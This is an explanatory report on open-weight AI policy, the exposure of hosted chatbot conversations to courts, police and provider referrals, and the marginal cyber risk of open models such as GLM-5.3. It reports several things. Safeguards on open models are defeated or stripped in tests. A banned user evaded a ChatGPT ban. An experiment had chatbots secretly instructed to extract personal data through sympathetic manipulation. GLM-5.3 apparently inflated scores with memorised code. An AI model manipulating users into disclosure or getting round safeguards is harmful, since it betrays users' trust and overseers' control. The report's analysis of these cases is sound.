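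In July the State Department warned American companies about the risks of Chinese models, according to Open Source For You. Later that month the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, doubted that distillation explained the quality of Moonshot's Kimi K3, as did Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures.

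Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They argued that open weights let small firms and universities use advanced AI, keep prices down through competition, and let organisations control their own data. They added that closed models aren't safe by default, since people can breach or misuse them too, and that having only a few closed models would leave society with single points of failure. They asked the government to fund shared computing and data, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

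OpenAI and Google joined within days, and the list had 77 names by the following Tuesday, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Anthropic did not sign, but it also opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

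Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and others build products on free models. That doesn't make them wrong, and OpenAI and Google signed even though open models compete with their own. A bigger weakness is that they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" while admitting that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. If nobody can recall a model, a rule adopted only after harm is demonstrated will come too late for that model.

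### How federal policy treats open models

The administration has since set up an officially voluntary safety review for advanced models. In August, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excluded open models. In October the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, among other things.

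MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants them to go through the same review as closed ones. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during testing, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be odd to review the newer model less strictly, since Meta couldn't withdraw its weights once they were published.

Some critics say reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. That comparison slightly understates the difference, because a closed model's provider can monitor its fine-tuning service and stop customers who misuse it. A better answer is to test the open model with its safeguards removed, since some users will run it that way.

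Some state lawmakers, by contrast, have sought to limit restrictions on computing. In 2025 Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which lets the state restrict people's lawful use of their own computing equipment only when doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed similar measures that year. The Montana law would make it hard for the state to forbid the novelist from running a model at home. It would probably still let the state punish the teacher's former pupil, because it protects only lawful uses, and the compelling interests it recognises include protecting people from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes. The law also could not block a federal ban, because valid federal law overrides state law.

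The free-speech clause of the US constitution's First Amendment might protect the publication of model weights. In the 1990s, the government treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, and people who wanted to publish it sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read weights in that way, so the argument for protecting them is weaker. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections.

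### What a ban would have to reach

As of November 2026, a ban on open weights was still hypothetical. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) discusses what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. It would have to work on developers, download sites, cloud companies and people at home.

American developers are the easiest to regulate. If Congress forbade Meta to publish a model, and the courts upheld the law, Meta would presumably obey, but Moonshot wouldn't have to. The government could put Moonshot on the Entity List, which requires companies to get a licence before sending a listed firm American technology, but this alone wouldn't stop an American from downloading Kimi. Sanctions could forbid all dealings with Moonshot. However, the main sanctions statute does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials", and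 a court might decide that this includes weights.

MacCarthy points out that American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. Hugging Face could take down the official copy of Kimi quickly, but it would struggle to find the others. A site can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up had improved, or to a later version hosted in Europe. Rio de Janeiro's city government, for example, has published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A ban on every descendant of a Chinese model would cover Rio's, but people could evade a narrower ban with a little extra training.

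Governments could probably best enforce a ban on an open model through cloud companies. Most people who want to use the leading open-weight models must rent machines, and a few large firms own many of them. A firm that openly sells access to a banned model is also easy to find. But a customer can rent an empty server and install the model privately, and the cloud company won't know unless it inspects what its customers run. A thorough ban would therefore require some of the surveillance that people use private servers to avoid. Customers could also rent from a country that hasn't banned the model. MacCarthy considers this the real enforcement problem and wants the United States and China to cooperate on it.

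A ban would least affect people who run models at home. American officials reportedly admit that they can't realistically remove or block models that people have already downloaded. To find the files, police would have to search private computers. A ban would still make newer models harder to get, and old copies would gradually become outdated. But it would do little to stop offenders from using the image generators they already have, which are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. So the teacher would benefit less from a ban than a company worried about hacking by the largest models.

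Opponents of a ban say that "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it. MacCarthy answers that people said the same about guns, and many countries banned guns anyway and became safer. He is right that a law can be useful without stopping everyone, but guns can't be copied for free as model weights can. Child abuse images, his other example, are a closer match because they are files. Prohibition has made them much harder to come across by accident, but it hasn't closed the dark web forums where people share them.

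Restrictions would mainly burden people who obey the law. Hugging Face investigated its break-in with GLM-5.2, a foreign open-weight model that worked through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Uren gives this as a reason not to ban such models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate. Limiting who may download a model would be milder, but an article in Just Security objects that developers would have to check users' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about misuse at home. Those checks would also create a record of users like the dissident Gladstein describes.

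Most of these difficulties begin once the weights are public, so a review before publication avoids them for any developer the government can reach. That is a good reason to prefer it to a ban afterwards. The review would not cover developers abroad unless their own governments did something similar or, as MacCarthy proposes, the United States required them to pass it before selling there. Uren suspected in July that Beijing would soon restrict releases too, but Moonshot was still publishing the weights of its best model in November.

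### When the state is the threat

None of this would reassure Gladstein's dissident, who needs protection from her own government. Even the GDPR leaves criminal investigations to separate rules and lets countries limit people's rights for national security. Its protections may also shrink, while a model on her laptop would stay the same if the law changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier for AI developers to rely on legitimate interest.

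Supporters of public rules can answer that most people will never run their own model, and that many decisions about them involve someone else's model. A patient doesn't choose which AI her hospital uses to summarise her notes, and a job applicant can't run the employer's screening software on his own laptop. A private model wouldn't help the man with HIV either, because his problem is what other people's models contain. For all three, legal duties on the hospital, the employer and the developer are the main protection available.

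The dissident also needs some legal protection. A government that fears private AI can make owning it a crime, and the model file on her laptop would then be evidence against her. Where courts still restrain the government, a law like Montana's could protect people who run models at home without taking anything away from the patient.

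## How exposed users of hosted models are, and whether it changes what they do

The provider probably still has the nurse's conversation with a chatbot about a strike, and an employee, a hacker, her employer's lawyers or the police could get it from there, though she may never hear of it again. Some of these routes have affected millions of conversations. Government demands for somebody's chats, which worry advocates most, have so far affected very few.

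### What happens to an ordinary conversation

OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then aims to erase it within 30 days. It may also train later models on the conversation unless the user has opted out. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford read the privacy policies of six American AI companies and concluded that all six trained on users' chats by default. Training on a chat probably does the user little harm, since a model rarely repeats something it saw only once, but it gives the company a reason to keep the chat.

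Advertising is another reason. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their adverts, and early in 2026 OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT. Both companies say they leave out sensitive subjects such as health, and OpenAI says advertisers don't see the conversations. But users have to trust the companies to recognise a sensitive subject. Few of Target's customers would have thought that buying unscented lotion was sensitive, yet Target used such purchases to help predict which customers were pregnant.

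Some of the provider's staff also read conversations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI's software flags chats in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and a human reviewer decides whether to tell the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that went through millions of messages and couldn't keep up. One woman who did this work felt as if she was reading people's diaries.

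Leaks can expose many people at once. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of strangers' conversations. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Users can't do much about such leaks except tell the provider less.

### Requests from governments

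Under OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), American police normally need a warrant or something equivalent to obtain a user's "content", which means what the user typed or uploaded and what the model answered. A subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for a name, an email address or payment details. OpenAI can disclose data without either in an emergency that threatens someone's life. It promises to tell users before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional.

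The table shows how many requests OpenAI received in four of the five half-years from January 2024 to June 2026.

| Period | Requests for content | Requests for account details | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 | 29 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

OpenAI disclosed content from 11 accounts in the first half of 2024 and from 17 in the second half. In the second half of 2025, it complied with 62 of 75 requests and disclosed content from 84 accounts. It complied with only one of the ten emergency requests in that period. For 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts the requests received. If those requests covered accounts at the same rate as in late 2025, police obtained conversations from about 160 accounts in six months.

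ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so that would be about one user in five million. The true figure is a little uncertain because American law lets companies report national-security requests only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249 accounts. Even at the top of that range, an ordinary user's risk would be tiny.

Requests are growing quickly, however. Requests for content rose more than ninefold between the first half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, while the number of weekly users roughly quadrupled between August 2024 and October 2025. Police are probably still learning that chatbots hold useful evidence. Anthropic received only two requests for content in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. Governments sent Meta 374,516 requests for user data in the first half of 2025, according to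 Voronoi, and Meta supplied data in about 79% of cases. If people come to tell chatbots as much as they tell Facebook and WhatsApp, there's no obvious reason for police to request chatbot data less often.

Exposure also varies widely between users, which the average doesn't show. Someone who only asks for recipes has almost nothing to fear from a warrant, while a journalist with a source inside the government may have a good deal to fear. A dissident also has to think about requests from her own government. OpenAI's American company will sometimes answer a foreign legal demand directly, if it considers this consistent with American law and human rights norms. Otherwise the foreign government must use a treaty or another formal channel between states. A government on good terms with the United States might get her data by describing her protest as a crime.

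Police may also want a conversation for reasons its author could not have predicted. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) describes how US Department of Homeland Security investigators had failed to identify the person running a child exploitation site. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts, including one that imagined Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. The investigators then asked OpenAI who had typed them. Although the prompts were harmless, they could help link someone who had carefully stayed anonymous to a named account.

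If a power takes away freedom only in proportion to the chance that someone will use it, a one-in-five-million chance takes away almost none. But the non-domination argument is about what the holder of the record could do unchecked, however rarely it happens, so the low odds don't rebut it. A republican might worry less about these 146 requests than about other routes to the record, since a judge must normally approve a warrant, while an employee can open a chat without approval from anyone outside the company.

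### The New York Times and other people's conversations

Civil lawsuits have reached far more conversations than the police have. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission. They wanted ChatGPT's records to find out how often it reproduced their work, which meant looking at conversations with people who had nothing to do with the case.

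In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat records it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Until then, many people who deleted a conversation had good reason to believe it would soon be gone, but OpenAI kept it.

The publishers then asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names and other identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but Wang refused. OpenAI protested that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025).

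On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order for the whole sample. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Wang had given users' privacy enough weight. She had considered the 20 million limit, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting the publishers' use of the records. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

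The harm to any one user is probably slight, despite these numbers. Only the publishers' lawyers and experts may see the 20 million conversations, and they want to count news articles, not learn about users' private lives. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that people should not over-dramatise the order. Ryan Kriger, a former lawyer in the Federal Trade Commission's privacy division, couldn't imagine the publishers' lawyers trying to work out who the users were. He had less sympathy for OpenAI, which would have had fewer conversations to hand over if it had kept fewer.

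Removing names protects the nurse less than it protects someone asking about pasta. If her conversation mentions the ward, the strike date and a colleague who might inform on her, anyone who works at the hospital could recognise it, so she is relying on the court's rules about who reads it. She also had no say in the decision, because users who aren't parties to the case don't usually hear that their chats are in the sample. OpenAI argued for her privacy, but it also had its own interest in limiting the publishers' evidence.

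Her employer would have to ask for the chats more directly. If she sued the hospital for dismissing her, its lawyers could demand the relevant chats from her, as they could her emails. They could also subpoena the provider. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users where it legally can, and that it may object if a party to a lawsuit hasn't first tried to get the records from the other side. If the nurse had used a local model, there would be no provider to subpoena, but a court could still order her to produce the conversations saved on her laptop.

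### Asking Claude for a defence

Bradley Heppner, an American executive, learned in 2025 that prosecutors were investigating him. They accused him of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Without instruction from his lawyers, he used Claude to work out what he might argue in his defence, and later shared the results with them. When FBI agents arrested him in November, they searched his home and took about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

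His lawyers argued that prosecutors weren't allowed to read the documents. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to obtain legal advice. The law also gives some protection to "work product", material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) decided that neither protection applied.

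Claude is not a lawyer, which Rakoff thought was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. He also found that Heppner couldn't reasonably have expected confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train on it and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Finally, he found that Heppner hadn't used Claude to obtain legal advice, though he thought this a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they hadn't told him to, so Rakoff considered whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which says it doesn't give any. If they had told him to use it, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. The work product claim failed because no lawyer had asked for the documents and they didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy.

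Other courts have given more protection to people who prepare their cases with a chatbot. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a June ruling that a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations could qualify as work product. The Texas judge agreed with two federal courts that people lose this protection when they show material to an opponent or make it much more likely that an opponent will get it, and that typing it into a chatbot does neither. He still ordered the plaintiff to hand over the case evidence it had shared with ChatGPT. So whether an American can keep legal arguments drafted with AI private depends on the court.

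A local model would have given the defendant in *Heppner* a better answer only on confidentiality, because no company's privacy policy would have applied. The agents found the papers in his home, and they would have found the same papers if he had used a model on his laptop. A local model isn't a lawyer either, and his lawyers wouldn't have told him to use that one.

### When the provider reports its own users

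In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for content. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse, or about 870 for every government request. Governments therefore learn much more from the reports OpenAI volunteers than from their own requests.

OpenAI's reports may include the user's details, information about the child and the illegal material itself. The centre reviews them and passes them to the police. The total of 126,597 isn't a count of offenders, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same person or image and counts later additions as separate reports. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025. It compares uploads with known abuse images and uses software to look for previously unknown ones.

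Few people would want providers to stop doing this. A report can lead the police to a child who is being abused now, and offenders fear being reported enough to warn each other off hosted models. But even this kind of monitoring can flag innocent people. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. A parent who sent a chatbot a similar photograph to ask about the swelling would run much the same risk.

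Threats of violence are harder to judge. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, and the company had banned it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Staff considered telling the police but decided the conversations didn't warrant it, as OpenAI confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). She got round the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

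Teachers, students and a principal who survived the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting sued OpenAI in California on 2 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Their suits claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's government filed its own suit later that month, alleging that "one telephone call" to the Canadian police could have prevented the attack (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

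No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that the matter belongs in British Columbia. It also refused the province's request for the shooter's chats. The public still doesn't know what she wrote, so it can't judge whether OpenAI's staff missed a clear warning or made a reasonable decision that turned out terribly.

They might hesitate because the software could flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was planning an attack, and the software caught all of them but wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand. It would flag 800 dangerous people and about 800,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but any system that looks for something very rare has this problem. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) acknowledges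 that people also discuss violence in fiction, in history and when they are frightened or angry.

OpenAI's policy, as described that month, is to tell the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. The user doesn't have to name a target, a method and a time. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals had helped disrupt violent plots, but didn't say how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a public report every six months, starting in early 2027.

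At least one earlier referral looks justified. In March a 25-year-old man in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a car park. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said he didn't own the guns he had claimed to have bought, but his former girlfriend would probably not have wanted OpenAI to wait to find out. If he had used a local model, nobody would have read the messages and alerted the FBI.

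A case in Brazil is harder to assess. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and orders to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked the replies, which might have shown whether ChatGPT had responded as if to a plan, a story or something else.

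Anthropic also reports some users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, describes two referrals within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat against the company's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic hasn't published a threshold for such reports. The complaint is fair whatever one thinks of the two cases, because users can't tell what might get them reported. A judge doesn't approve a referral, as one normally would a warrant, so the only check beforehand is the company's own judgement.

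Under better rules, providers would publish their thresholds, give the police the whole exchange, count their false alarms and let an independent body inspect a sample of their decisions. They could keep monitoring, but their power over users would be less arbitrary. These rules would not satisfy someone who wants no monitoring.

### Do people hold back?

If people know that someone might read what they write, they may ask different questions. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting data from large internet companies. People suddenly had a reason to feel watched, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after the revelations.

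In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Monthly views had risen from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before Edward Snowden's revelations about NSA surveillance in June 2013. Within two months they fell back to 2.2 million, and they were still below 2.5 million more than a year later. Articles on less sensitive subjects didn't show the same fall.

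Part of the drop may have been interest fading after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which probably sent many people to articles about terrorism. That makes the fall from the peak look more dramatic than it should, but it doesn't easily explain why the earlier upward trend failed to return.

For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the American government, or to embarrass them in front of people they knew. After the Snowden revelations, American searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell, but only by a few per cent. In other countries, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell as well.

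A later version of the study covered 41 countries and found that a drop in health searches explained part of the effect. People who feel watched may not think carefully about who is watching or why, so they may avoid these searches even though the NSA has little interest in their health. The man with blood in his urine could put off a useful question for the same reason.

Neither study followed individuals, so some people may have switched to another search engine or used software that hid their identity, and still asked their question. The studies also measured the effect of a huge news story, and a line in a privacy policy might have no effect. They support the claim that surveillance can discourage lawful reading, but they don't show how much it discourages people from using chatbots.

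Whether exposure changes what people ask hosted models is harder to measure, because AI companies don't publish people's prompts the way Wikipedia publishes its traffic. A good experiment would tell a randomly chosen half of a large group of users that staff might read their chats and report them to the police, then compare what the two halves asked over several months. The studies closest to this are about how much people reveal.

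In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an on-screen interviewer, telling some that a person controlled it and others that it was automated. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of revealing things, showed more sadness and tried less hard to make a good impression. This helps explain why people confide in chatbots. It also suggests that they might confide less if they remembered that a reviewer could read the conversation.

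In a 2025 experiment, Xiao Zhan and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, some of which were secretly instructed to collect personal information. Those chatbots obtained much more of it than ordinary ones did. The most effective approach was to be friendly and sympathetic, which also made people worry less about their privacy than the other approaches did. Many participants didn't notice that the chatbots were collecting their information, so they weren't knowingly trading privacy for something useful.

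Outside the laboratory, many people tell chatbots about private matters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, used software to classify a large sample of conversations and put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so that share is roughly 340 million messages a week. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than a million people every week, many of whom may have told nobody else.

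Some users take precautions. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) records 751,976 requests from users worldwide to delete their data in 2024. About 200 million people were using ChatGPT each week by that August, so even if every request came from a different person, well under 1% of users had asked. Some of them may only have wanted to close an old account.

This counts against the claim that surveillance by AI companies is already silencing most of their users, but it is weaker evidence that nobody is holding back. A person who decides not to ask about abortion, or about leaving a violent husband, leaves no message to classify. The enthusiasts on r/LocalLLaMA who moved their private work to their own machines don't appear in OpenAI's figures either. Any such effect probably falls mostly on people with a particular reason to be afraid, so it would hardly show in an average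 over hundreds of millions of users.

People's willingness to confide also makes the records more revealing. The nurse trusts the chatbot, so she writes what she really thinks of her manager in the angry letter. If she were too nervous to write it, she would lose some freedom to think, but the provider would have little that could be used against her. She may become more careful if she later reads about police referrals or court orders, but the provider will already have the letter. She can delete it, although in the summer of 2025 deletion might not have removed it from the provider's records.

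## How much harm open models add

If the nurse had written her strike letter with a local model, no provider would have kept a copy. But a capable open model might help a gang break into her hospital's computers, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. Gangs were doing this long before anyone could download a language model, so only the danger the model adds should be weighed against her privacy.

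### Harm compared with what?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed estimating a model's marginal risk, the harm its release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. They complained that studies often showed a model producing something dangerous without checking whether people could already get it elsewhere, such as through a search engine. If gangs hack 100 hospitals a year now and would hack 110 with a new open model, the release adds ten hacks a year.

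Applied to the hospital, their framework goes roughly like this:

1. **Threat:** who would attack the hospital, and which part of the work would the model do?
2. **Existing risk:** how often do such attacks succeed without open models?
3. **Existing defences:** what already stops them?
4. **Added risk:** what evidence is there that the open model makes attacks easier, cheaper or more common?
5. **Ease of defence:** how easily could the hospital and its software suppliers adapt?

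The last step is for researchers to state their assumptions and what they don't know. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. They thought the evidence of added harm was fairly clear for sexual deepfakes but too limited to judge most other dangers.

How much harm an open model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. If developers compare each new model only with the last open one, they can all truthfully say that their release adds little, even as the total danger keeps growing. It therefore makes sense to compare a new model both with the open models people already have and with a world that has none.

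### GLM-5.3 and the hospital

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it for this through practice in controlled environments. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai argued small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too.

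GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-weight base as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes. A teenager couldn't run the model on a home computer, but a ransomware gang could afford to rent or buy the machines.

The gang could already do much of the work without an open model. As Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out, researchers can find many of the same flaws as the most advanced models without using those models. The gang may not even need a new flaw. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that much real-world harm comes from flaws that software makers have already disclosed and fixed, because many users haven't installed the fix. A hospital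 that can't easily take its scanners offline for an update may stay exposed for a long time.

The hospital's existing defences include those updates, backups, limits on what each account can access, and staff who watch the network. Most of them work equally well whether a person or a model planned the attack.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single task, but that AI agents nobody else can monitor could speed up many tasks at once. One person could supervise several agents as they broke into networks and spread through them. If Saxe is right, a gang gains more from cheap, private labour than from a brilliant new exploit, and tests that only count exploits will miss part of the danger.

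### What the testers found

In September Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public in April because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes the design of the tests, which all ran in isolated environments. In one test, the models had to build a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for a known bug in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

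On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

GLM-5.3 failed about seven times in eight on the Chrome test. But a gang can run the model repeatedly and needs only one attempt to work, so the high failure rate offers limited reassurance.

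*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), adds that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The techniques that defeated them did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These failures are a fair criticism of Z.ai, but they matter less for marginal risk than they seem to. As NIST (2026), the American standards agency, noted about GLM-5.2, people who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards however robust they are. Better refusals would therefore mainly have stopped people who give up easily.

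Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and the findings support its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST and sells no models, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. It estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI does, however, belong to a government department that promotes American industry.

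The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out an entire attack, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to plan several dependent stages and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical. Irregular sells AI testing and has worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it benefits when people worry about AI hacking.

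Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's high scores depended partly on code it had memorised in training. In separate tests, the model had to find bugs that researchers had planted in open-source code, and memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model might do worse on a hospital's private software, which was not in its training data. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so comparisons between models are probably more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

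### How long the gap lasts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but not GLM-5.3. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally require ten years' experience, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. One of these was a 32-step attack on a company, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

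GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the company network. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models. Open models were also cheaper to use. A run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable closed models. However, these networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the results don't show how the model would do against a well-defended hospital.

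AISI sells nothing either, though it depends on AI companies for early access to their models. It warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. On Anthropic's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 roughly matched that jump within five months. Barry estimated a longer cyber lag for the same model, so the lag depends on the test as well as the model.

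How much harm open models add also depends on what developers choose to train. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in tests of cyberattack ability by the British and American institutes, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 was one of the best open models for general work, so a developer can apparently publish a very useful model without making it as good at hacking as GLM-5.3.

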